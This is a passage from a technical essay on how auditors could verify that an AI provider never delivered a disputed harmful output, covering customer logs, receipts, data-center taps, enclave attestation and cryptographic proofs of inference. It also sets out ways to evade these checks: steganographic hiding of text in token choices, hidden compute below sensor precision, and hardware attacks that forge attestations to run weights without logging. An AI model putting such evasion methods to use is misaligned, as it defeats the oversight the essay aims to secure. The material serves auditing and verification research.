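Customers often have the most practical independent record. Suppose a hospital sends all its requests through its own gateway, a server that forwards and logs them. If the hospital's log contains an authentic answer that the provider's log lacks, the provider's log is incomplete. A match between the two logs for all of March is good evidence that the provider logged the hospital's traffic properly, but little evidence about other customers' traffic. Most people use the provider's app, and no third party can read the answers they receive in transit, because internet companies carry them only in encrypted form.

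Bills cover more customers in less detail. Businesses usually pay by the token, so their bills show how many tokens they used. If the provider deletes a 500-token answer from its log but not from the bill, the customer's total will be 500 tokens higher than the log's. That is only a billionth of the provider's daily output, but an auditor can find it by checking one account at a time, as long as both sides count tokens identically. The check fails if the provider also leaves the answer off the bill, since few customers report being undercharged, or if it replaces the answer with harmless text of the same length. Free users have no bill to compare.

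If the provider signed a receipt for each answer, individual users could also check the log. The receipt would contain the answer's hash and a promise to include it in the log, so anyone with a receipt for a missing answer could prove the omission. Suppose one device in 1,000 automatically checks its receipts against the log. The chance that no device detects an omission is 99.9 percent if the provider leaves out one answer, but less than 1 percent if it leaves out 5,000 at random.

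Receipts would be more useful in the dispute over the screenshot, because the person who posted it could prove the answer was genuine by producing one. A missing receipt would be weaker evidence of forgery, because people lose files and a service that fails to log an answer might also fail to issue a receipt.

An auditor can also create an independent record by opening ordinary accounts, sending test requests and later looking for the answers in the log. If the log randomly misses one output in 1,000, then 3,000 test requests have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one gap. But the gaps may not be random. If the log fails only when a filter withdraws an answer, the test can't detect the fault unless some of the requests trigger the filter.

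### Taps on a data center

Researchers studying international agreements on AI face the same problem on a larger scale. They want one country to be able to check that another isn't doing secret AI work. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed monitoring computing hardware to verify rules on large training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also cover the use of finished models. Their framework involves checking a country's declared uses of AI chips and ruling out large undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centers. They adapted it from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check declared nuclear material and look for undeclared material.

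An inspector could record everything that crosses the boundary of a known data center. Harack and colleagues described such a "digital perimeter" in 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving the building and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator stored the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data and show, in a secure facility, which declared work it came from.

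Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controls. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without any software, would let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. The inspector could use another splitter to check that the operator hadn't changed the hashes on the way.

If the operator has misreported a share p of the records, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting that affects one record in 1,000. But if the operator has hidden one answer among the 31 billion outputs sent in March, the same 3,200 checks have about a one-in-10-million chance of finding it. The inspector could instead demand an explanation for every hash. The operator would then have to keep all its customers' data for the whole period, so it could not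 promise them zero data retention.

An operator could also hide one text inside another. Because a model's outputs vary slightly between runs, the operator can encode the hidden text in choices between almost equally likely tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get past an inspector who re-runs the requests. At that rate, hiding 2,000 bytes of instructions would take about 160,000 tokens of innocent text. A government might smuggle out research results this way. The method hardly matters for the screenshot, because an ordinary chatbot user wouldn't receive an answer in that form.

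The design still needs testing on real hardware, and it assumes that physical monitoring has ruled out every other route for data to leave the building. It doesn't record what the chips compute internally. Taps between the chips could record that, but Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the inspector would probably have to examine a sample, which could miss a single answer.

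### Accounting for chip-hours

An inspector can also look for hidden work by adding up computing time. Baker and colleagues describe a system where trusted software issues a signed certificate for each job, stating how many chip-hours it took. If 100,000 chips run for 24 hours, the certificates should add up to 2.4 million chip-hours, so the total will be too low if the operator withholds one. Without trusted software on the chips, the inspector could estimate the chips' total use from power meters and re-run some of the declared jobs to check how much computing they needed. Either way, hidden work would change a record that the operator doesn't control, if the measurement is precise enough.

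Suppose the hypothetical provider has 100,000 accelerators, the chips that run AI models, and an inspector can account for 99 percent of their capacity. If each accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second, the remaining 1 percent could produce 86.4 billion tokens a day, or about 173 million answers of 500 tokens. That equals 17 percent of the provider's declared output. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second in their estimates, which would double the hidden total.

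At 1,000 tokens a second, one answer uses half a second of an accelerator's capacity. The 100,000 accelerators together provide 8.64 billion accelerator-seconds a day, so ruling out one hidden answer would require measurements accurate to about one part in 17 billion. Baker and colleagues aim only to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and they warn that small deployments could fall within the margin of error of physical sensors.

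More detailed measurements would help detect some violations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which is about using the electric current that chips draw to check declared work, cites recordings of Nvidia chips that include training hidden within ordinary use. Training might leave a recognizable pattern in the current. But writing instructions for a nerve agent takes essentially the same kind of computation as writing a cake recipe, so an inspector would be very unlikely to tell them apart by the current. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes power monitoring as deployable now and meters built into chips to count their operations as still needing research.

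All of these methods require the inspector to know where the chips are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. In the one analysis they rely on, satellite images reliably revealed data centers that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They conclude that if an operator actively concealed its facilities, inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 1,000 tokens a second each, 10,000 chips could produce 1.7 billion answers a day, more than the hypothetical provider's entire service does.

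A company accused over one screenshot is more likely to have faulty logging software, or a test server that nobody connected to the main log, than a secret data center. Employees may know about these problems and could disclose them through whistleblower programs or staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues include among the methods that countries could use with relatively little preparation. But neither method would reveal a fault that no employee had noticed.

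## Hardware enclaves and attested inference

A service that can't send an answer without logging it would not be subject to the limit that Zhao proved for self-kept logs. Building one would probably require enclaves, which are protected regions of a computer's memory. The processor encrypts an enclave and stops other programs, including the operating system, from accessing it, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its contents. Intel's SGX protects one program at a time, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

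### Remote attestation step by step

An outsider can't see whether a distant server is using an enclave, so the chip has to supply evidence through a procedure called remote attestation. It begins with a measured boot, in which code built into the hardware hashes the first piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the next one, and so on up to the program that serves the model. At each step, the chip combines the new hash with the value in a protected register.

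Suppose the machine updates the register with the toy formula from the Merkle tree, which keeps the last two digits of 3x + 7y. If the register starts at 00 and the machine loads three components with hashes 12, 45 and 30, the register changes to 84, then 67, then 11. If someone alters the second component so that its hash is 46, the register ends at 32 instead. With a real hash, the altered software can't bring the register back to the expected value, because software can only add hashes to the register and can't set it directly.

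The chip puts the final value, called the measurement, in a statement and signs the statement with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Every attestation therefore depends on trusting a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia, whereas a cryptographic proof of inference needs no trusted chip. The statement also includes a random number that the verifier has just sent, so that the operator can't reuse a statement from when the machine was running different software.

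The verifier, which might be a customer's app or an auditor's server, checks the signature, the manufacturer's list of revoked keys, the random number, and whether the measurement belongs to software it has approved. Leaving out one check can make the others useless. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests several small AI providers' attestations every day, lists two such gaps. A checking tool from Phala read statements from Nvidia and Intel without verifying their signatures. A gateway run by NEAR had no list of approved measurements, so it would accept any up-to-date TDX enclave, whatever software was inside.

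Finally, a machine that passes attestation receives its decryption keys. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which summarizes a report written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a keyserver that releases these keys only to machines whose attestation is valid. A machine running other software would have the encrypted data but could not read it. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* also describes the problem of getting a long-lived key to each new server when providers start and stop servers constantly.

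### What an attested reply proves

The software in the enclave could create a signing key at startup, include the public half in the attestation, and sign every answer together with its request. *AEX* specifies a format for such signatures. For streamed answers, it chains the hashes of the chunks, so verification fails if a chunk is missing or out of order. Like an ordinary signed receipt, a signed answer could prove that a screenshot is genuine, and it would also show that a particular program, running on a particular kind of chip, returned the text in response to that request.

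However, the attestation may not identify the model. The measurement covers the software, which can load the weights later as data. Unless the measured code checks the weights against a commitment, the same measurement could accompany any model. According to the registry, on May 5, 2026, a client program checked model names and detected that a provider was silently serving a Qwen model to a user who had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1.

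A measurement also has to be linked to source code that somebody has read, so the provider must publish the code and a build process that gives everyone the same file. Even then, a valid attestation can describe unsafe software. The registry found that the provider RedPill was starting some models from a development version of its system, which let the operator log in remotely. The attestation accurately reported this version, and no check by the customer could have removed the operator's remote access.

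A user may also connect to a different machine from the one that passed the check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. An honest user could therefore believe that an answer came from an enclave whose log doesn't contain it.

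The biggest gap in using attestation to prove that a model never produced an output is the machines that nobody checks. If a provider declares 1,000 servers and all of them pass attestation, the auditor knows what those 1,000 are running. But an undeclared server could have produced the disputed output without changing any of the 1,000 attestations.

### Sealing the weights and forcing a log entry

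The provider could deal with undeclared servers by making the model unusable on them. It would encrypt the weights and give the key to a keyserver run by an outside organization, which would release it only to enclaves with an approved measurement. Another organization would run the log. For each request, the approved software would:

1. generate the answer inside the enclave;
2. send the answer to the log, encrypted so that only an auditor can read it;
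3. wait for a signed receipt from the log's operator;
4. release the answer to the user.

The user would get no answer unless a receipt arrived. Declared servers couldn't skip the log, and any undeclared server would have only encrypted weights. An auditor who examined March's 31 billion entries and found no instructions for a nerve agent could then return "supported" for the period claim, as long as the design worked as intended and the auditor could recognize such instructions.

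Crashes would cause few problems. If an enclave failed after receiving the receipt, the log would contain an answer that never reached the user, so the auditor might overcount delivered outputs but would not undercount them. If it failed after generating an answer but before logging it, the answer would go unrecorded, but no user would have seen it. The provider should therefore limit its claim to delivered outputs. It could also log answers before its filter checks them, so that the log includes most of the answers the filter blocks.

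At about 2 kilobytes per answer, the log would receive 23 megabytes a second and hold about 62 terabytes by the end of March. Waiting for a receipt might add a hundredth of a second to a complete answer. A streaming service would need a receipt for each chunk, but it could generate the next chunk while waiting. Outages would be more disruptive than this delay. If the log were available 99.9 percent of the time, the whole service would stop for about 45 minutes in March.

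Anthropic has suggested a related safeguard for its own design, in which the enclave would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier. Requiring a log receipt would work in much the same way.

### Five conditions

The design supports a claim only under five conditions.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Claims affected |
|---|---|---|
| No readable copy of the weights exists outside the enclaves | The provider can run the model on a machine that logs nothing | Item, period and all-copies |
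| The claim covers no time before the provider sealed the weights | Earlier service, training and testing are missing from the log | All-copies, and item or period claims about earlier dates |
| The approved code is sound | Answers escape the log, or the filters don't work as described | All four, though for capability claims only those about the whole system |
| Nobody has compromised the hardware | An ordinary computer passes as an enclave and obtains the key | Item, period and all-copies |
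| Nobody can roll back the log | The provider can replace entries made after a chosen moment | Item, period and all-copies |

The condition about readable copies is very hard to verify. The provider trained the model, so it normally had the weights in readable form before encrypting them. Handing over the key doesn't erase the originals, and nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a file. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on a one-terabyte drive. One server with eight accelerators, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, could use that copy to produce about 1.4 million answers a day.

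In principle, the provider could train the model inside enclaves so that no readable copy ever existed outside them. It would have to seal thousands of chips for months and either log what the model generated during training or exclude that period from its claim. Almost no existing model could therefore support a claim about all copies, and releasing the weights openly would rule out such a claim completely.

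Sealing one model also doesn't cover the provider's other models. An item or period claim concerns the whole service, which may send some requests to an older, unsealed model. The provider would have to seal every model it serves, or publish an app that rejects replies without a valid attestation, though the app would protect only the people who used it.

Code is easier to review when there is less of it. In Anthropic's design, only a small program called the loader can decrypt data and pass it to the accelerators. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted area and can change often. The loader accepts only programs that the company's build server has signed after several engineers reviewed them. A regulator would want at least one reviewer from outside the company.

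The log needs a separate operator because an enclave has no reliable memory after a restart. If the provider kept the log, it could restart the enclave with yesterday's copy, and the software would continue as if today's entries had never existed. A separate operator can refuse to replace entries and include a fresh random number from the enclave in each receipt. This protection fails if the operator colludes with the provider.

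The design adds little support for claims about a model's capabilities, because the log records only what the model did and can't show how it would respond to different prompts. Attestation can still show that the provider is serving the same version it tested.

### Systems built to keep nothing

Companies already use much of this machinery, but mostly for the opposite purpose. They want to assure users that nobody is storing their data.

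Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple introduced the system in 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute*, which requires the servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none afterward, "including via logging or for debugging". Even Apple's staff may not see the data. Apple originally ran the system only on its own chips, but *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a version on Google Cloud that combines Nvidia GPUs with Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all of it for inspection.

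Google announced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's AI chips (TPUs), and a user's device checks an attestation before sending anything. Google promises that nobody but the user, not even Google, can read the data. A year later, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on the TPU 8tx, which Google pairs with AMD processors to provide confidential inference.

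Anthropic's system was still at the research stage when the company described it. It aims to protect users' data and prevent theft of the model's weights. Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an accelerator was not yet well established. Anthropic therefore planned to rely on its computing suppliers for physical security and the software that separates virtual machines.

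Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs have their own enclave features, which slow inference only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports that H100 and H200 chips slowed by less than 7 percent for most typical language-model requests and by almost nothing for the largest models and longest texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU. At a 7 percent slowdown, a provider with 100,000 accelerators might need about 7,500 more to serve the same traffic.

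As with zero data retention, a company that keeps nothing has no record to search when someone attributes, say, a libelous email summary to its system. It could compromise by running a classifier inside the enclave and logging only its verdicts. If the classifier catches 95 percent of nerve-agent instructions and flagged none of March's 31 billion outputs, the service is unlikely to have delivered many such instructions, but it could easily have delivered one. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a million, it would flag about 31,000 in March, and nobody could review them unless the enclave had kept their text. If it did keep that text, the provider would have to tell users about this exception to its privacy promise.

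### Forged attestations

In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with little money could forge an attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 using second-hand equipment. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with the highest trust status, and could then sign a statement describing any software on any machine. They also passed off one computer's Nvidia attestation as another's, which let them run AI workloads with no enclave protection while passing the check.

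This attack could permanently defeat the sealed design. A provider could use one forged attestation to get the key from the keyserver, decrypt the weights and run them on a machine that logs nothing. The provider could still use the decrypted weights after the device was removed or the server replaced.

An attack published in September 2026 costs even less. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device whose parts cost $159, not counting labor. The attack works because the chips' memory encryption doesn't let the processor tell when the data it decrypts is out of date. The researchers made a TDX server use old data, which gave a virtual machine with a backdoor the measurement of an approved one. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier devices for this type of memory could only eavesdrop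 on memory traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed. Like TEE.fail, it requires control of the server's software and brief physical access.

Two other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports, according to Tom's Hardware. It worked every time the researchers tried it. *Mior*, published in September 2026, achieves similar results through a different weakness in the same part of AMD's chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with an update, and verifiers can then reject machines that haven't installed it.

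Some attacks steal secrets without forging an attestation. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' prompts by watching how software inside a TDX virtual machine used memory, without decrypting it. They also recovered the secret key from a standard test program known to leak this way. If the software that decrypts a model's weights had a similar weakness, the operator might learn the key too. According to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), developers can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on writing enclave software. *SKYFALL* describes another attack, in which an operator extracts data from AMD's protected virtual machines.

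Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that, for the same reason, it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against.

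The researchers had set up a bot that issued false attestations with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 so that verifiers would reject those attestations. But Intel can revoke a key only once it knows that someone has extracted it, and a provider that extracted a key from its own server would have a strong reason not to disclose it.

### When the provider owns the machines

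Enclaves are most convincing when the person who wants to cheat can't get near the hardware. A hospital that rents an enclave from a large cloud company benefits from the guards, cameras and biometric locks at that company's data centers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that attaching a device to a server there would involve several people, any of whom might leave traces or report it.

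If the provider accused over the screenshot owns the data center, it employs the guards and can give its engineers as much time with a server as they need. It also controls the server's software, which is the other requirement for these attacks. A dishonest provider would need to extract only one key, whereas an honest one would have to protect thousands of servers to convince the auditor that nobody had extracted any.

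Attestation doesn't establish where a server is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and according to the essay, anyone can run it at home on a suitable Intel server. The resulting TDX attestation looks just like one from Google's data center, because Google hasn't signed anything that ties its hardware to its premises.

Several companies are working on evidence of where a machine is and who owns it. Some blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors known to be in secure places. Intel has published a format for operators to sign statements that they control particular machines, though the tools weren't available when the essay appeared. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestations based on keys from at least two independent manufacturers. These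 measures would make it harder for an outsider to substitute a machine, but a provider's signed statement that it controls a server doesn't reassure someone who suspects the provider itself.

It would help if someone other than the developer held the machines. Anthropic is in a better position than a developer with its own data centers, because other companies run much of its hardware. But two of them, Amazon and Google, are also investors in Anthropic, so a regulator might not treat them as fully independent. Google is close to the hardest case, since it trains Gemini, designs the TPUs and owns many of the buildings they run in.

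If the provider insisted on using its own building, inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the servers and point cameras at them. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can install DDRop's device in minutes, and a key extracted with TEE.fail remains usable after the equipment is removed. An inspector who finds ordinary memory in every slot a week later therefore learns very little. The seals would have to be in place before the provider first had access to the servers, and someone would have to check the hardware before sealing it, because an attacker could have planted a device during shipping.

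## Re-running and cryptographic proofs of inference

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it and the people with physical access to that chip. An auditor can avoid relying on either by repeating the calculation, or the provider can prove its result cryptographically. Both methods support one narrow kind of negative claim.

### One request, one answer

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes the goal as evidence that

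y = F(W, x, r),

where W stands for the model's weights, x for the prompt, r for the random seed and y for the output. F is the whole calculation that turns these inputs into text, including settings such as the temperature. If the software is deterministic, F has exactly one value for each set of inputs. Proving that the inputs give y therefore also proves that they don't give any other text y′. The provider doesn't have to search for y′ or account for the rest of its traffic.

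Suppose the provider finds a log entry from March that has the same question as the nerve-agent screenshot but a refusal as the answer. The provider then proves that the logged prompt and seed produce that refusal. The same inputs can't also produce the instructions in the screenshot, so the screenshot didn't come from this entry.

The person who posted the screenshot can reply that it shows a different request. They may have regenerated the answer, which sends the same prompt with a new seed. They may have asked earlier questions that the screenshot leaves out, or saved instructions that the app adds to every prompt. The provider may have updated the model between the two requests. Each of these changes an input, and the proof covers only the inputs specified in it.

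The provider can sometimes rule out every seed without generating an answer for each one. Suppose it knows the full prompt and the model version, and its software uses 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion. It can run the disputed text through the model once to get the scores at each position, then check whether the noise from each seed would have picked each token in the screenshot in turn. Nearly all the wrong seeds should fail within a few dozen tokens. If every seed fails, that version could not have given that text in reply to that prompt. One accelerator could probably finish the search within hours, but with 64-bit seeds it would take about four billion times as long.

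A proof that the model gives y for some request also doesn't show that the service sent y to the user. An intruder on the server could have replaced the answer before it was sent, and the provider could still produce a valid proof for the original answer.

### Checking by running the model again

The simplest way to check F is to calculate it again. The Thinking Machines experiment with Feynman's birthplace showed that rounding differences can change an answer even at temperature 0, and that software can remove these differences by fixing the order of the additions. Most services don't use such software, so anyone who re-runs their requests has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

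TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, deals with this by comparing the model's internal values as well as its words. While the model generates text, the server takes the largest values from one of the model's last layers and compresses them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens at once. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms, even when the checker used different hardware.

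The fingerprints for a 500-token answer would take up about 4 kilobytes, or 4 terabytes a day for the hypothetical provider. But they don't show that the model generated the text. A provider could write a refusal by hand, feed it through the genuine model and record the internal values. The fingerprints would pass the check, even though the model might have given a completely different answer to the same prompt.

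DiFR, the method by Karvonen and colleagues, closes most of this gap by also repeating the random choices. The provider and the checker agree on how the software turns a seed into noise, so the checker can calculate which token the model should have picked at every step. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2. Their totals are 2.3, 1.9 and −0.2, so the software should pick the first. If the log contains the second token instead, and rounding normally moves a score by only about 0.01, the 0.4 difference between their totals is strong evidence that something other than rounding changed the choice.

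The checker adds up these shortfalls over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues reported that this method could tell a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly using 300 output tokens. A second version of the method, which compares compressed internal values, needed only two tokens.

The seed has to be fixed before the model answers, preferably by someone other than the provider. Otherwise, the provider could try thousands of seeds until one produced an acceptable refusal, then log that seed. Solberg's system derives the seed partly from a random number the client sends.

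Even with the right seed, tolerance weakens the claim that the model didn't produce a given output. If the noise had been 0.3 and 1.295, the first two totals would have been 2.300 and 2.295. An honest server might have picked either token, and the rest of the answer would depend on which. If a refusal and a set of instructions first differ at a near-tie like this, re-running can't establish which one the user got. If they first differ where the gap is large, the checker can reject the instructions with some confidence. The provider can avoid the problem by serving the model with deterministic software, which reportedly slows Thinking Machines' training runs by about 5 percent.

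Outsiders can't use these methods on a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that TOPLOC and DiFR require the weights, the full text of the context and the sampling seed, which a customer of a closed service never has. A provider's system prompt may be as secret as its weights. An auditor would need access to all of this, and the provider would have to keep every old model version usable for as long as people might dispute that version's answers.

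If two parties both have the weights but get different results, a third can settle the dispute without repeating the whole calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for two servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers compare their work at the midpoint to find which half contains their first disagreement, then repeat this within that half until they reach a single step that a referee can check. A calculation of a trillion steps would need about 40 rounds. Like any exact comparison, this requires deterministic software.

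### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the provider convince someone who never sees the weights. Systems differ in their details, but the usual steps are:

1. **Commit.** The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. **Run.** The software calculates the answer using only whole numbers, so that every rounding step has a definite result. It keeps all the intermediate values, which together form the trace.
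3. **Prove.** The software encodes the trace, puts the encoded values in a Merkle tree and reveals a small number of them. It hashes the tree's root to decide which ones, so the provider can't choose convenient positions.
4. **Verify.** The customer or auditor checks that the revealed values match the commitments and are consistent with the rules of the calculation.

The encoding lets a few checks catch a single wrong number. Suppose the correct values are 4, 7 and 10, and a cheat changes the last one to 11. A verifier who looked at one value at random would miss the change two times out of three. To prevent this, the prover treats the values as the heights of a curve at positions 0, 1 and 2, and extends the curve to many other positions. The correct values lie on the line 4 + 3x, and the altered ones lie on 4 + 2.5x + 0.5x². These meet only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 100, their heights are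 304 and 5,254. If the curve had a billion positions, one random check would miss the change about twice in a billion attempts. Real systems extend their curves much less far and make up for it with more checks. Solberg's system makes 153 queries per proof.

The prover mixes random values into the encoding so that the revealed positions contain no information about the original numbers. A verifier can then check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

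A provider that first commits to its weights after the screenshot appears could choose a version that it has since trained to refuse. It should therefore publish a commitment to the weights before serving them, and a commitment to each request and seed when the request arrives.

These proofs used to be very slow. According to Solberg, zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds beforehand for the one-time commitment. It also replaced some of the model's functions with approximations.

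### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that works with far larger models. The company tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says users can't currently tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the text, and presents cryptographic proofs as a solution.

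*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the software processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. Proving uses roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the one previous proof for this model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. At about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

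Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the one with the highest score after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. Pogorelec describes the result as a proof that one model generated one reply, which is generous for this default setting. The figure of 110 tokens a second counts the tokens in those windows, most of which the model reads and doesn't write. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test than whether each was the top choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the remaining part still passes as a complete reply.

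The high speed also depends on proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a rate of about 17 tokens a second for one request at a time. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Even in batches, one H100 would need about 77 minutes to prove all 500 tokens of an average answer with the default setting, and would produce more than 9 gigabytes of proofs.

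Proving one token can be enough to refute a screenshot, though. If the service always picks the highest-scoring token, the disputed text could have come from the prompt only if each of its tokens was the top choice after the prompt and the tokens before it. If the screenshot begins "To make", a single proof, taking about a minute, that the top choice after the prompt was "I", as in "I can't help with that", rules out the whole text as a reply to that prompt.

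This argument has three weak points in practice. Most chatbots sample at random, so the model's second or third choice often appears. The prompt and any shared opening must fit into 1,024 tokens, and a commercial chatbot's hidden instructions can be longer. The proof also covers a whole-number version of the model. According to Solberg, that version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If the service runs the 16-bit model, a proof about the whole-number version doesn't establish what the user saw.

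Errors could also come from the software. Anthropic's researchers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast C++ one on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover has no formal checks. That matters less for a negative claim, because a faulty prover can fail to make a proof or leak information, but it can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

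When the weights are public, a customer can check a model's work with much less computation. Merbaum and colleagues' system, also named Maverick, leaves the big matrix multiplications to the server. The customer's computer does the remaining steps and checks the server's results at random positions, using an encoding that spreads any error over many of them. A laptop could generate and check 7 to 15 tokens a second from the same 400-billion-parameter model. This helps someone who rents an open model from a company they don't trust, but it doesn't work for closed models because the customer needs the weights to run the check.

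### Proving a whole reply

Solberg's Sable comes closest to proving the negative claim for one request. A proof covers every generated token, the stopping rule and, if the service samples at random, the choices determined by the seed. Each step in the calculation has exactly one valid result, so a proof that the output was y rules out every other output y′ for those inputs.

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to produce a 134.8-mebibyte proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Checking the proof took about 19 seconds on one CPU core. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as ordinary 8-bit serving.

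The proof applies only if the service runs the whole-number model, which is slightly worse than the original. Its top choice matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 81.8 percent, down from 83.2. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The hypothetical provider would release that many in less than two seconds if it attached a proof to every answer, but it could still give a few to an auditor.

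Song objects to whole-number models altogether, because companies don't serve them. On a long text, an ordinary floating-point system will eventually disagree with the whole-number version, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof. FlashProve-Next, Song's independent design, doesn't change the serving software. The server records its intermediate values, and a background program proves that a random sample of them is correct to within the expected rounding error. The program also checks whether the sampling rule allows a random sample of the generated tokens.

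This approach detects large violations but tolerates smaller ones. At the default thresholds, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still be accepted. In a 500-token answer, that is up to 249 tokens, enough to turn a recipe for a nerve agent into a harmless chemistry lesson. A valid proof of the chemistry lesson therefore doesn't show that the model never generated the recipe. Song chose this tolerance because the goal was to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, which would usually change far more than half the calculation. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would still allow up to 49 altered tokens in a 500-token answer, and it would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6.

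| System | What one proof covers | Zero-knowledge | Reported size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default setting | One top-scoring token | Yes | 18.78 MB; 58.8 seconds alone, about 9 in a batch of 24 |
| FlashProve, optional setting | Every token of a stored reply, against a looser test | Yes | 18.78 MB for up to 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | The whole reply, including sampling and stopping | No | 134.8 MiB and 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
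| FlashProve-Next | The whole reply, but by default just under half its tokens can break the sampling rule | Intended, with part of the argument unfinished | 8 MiB and 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters |

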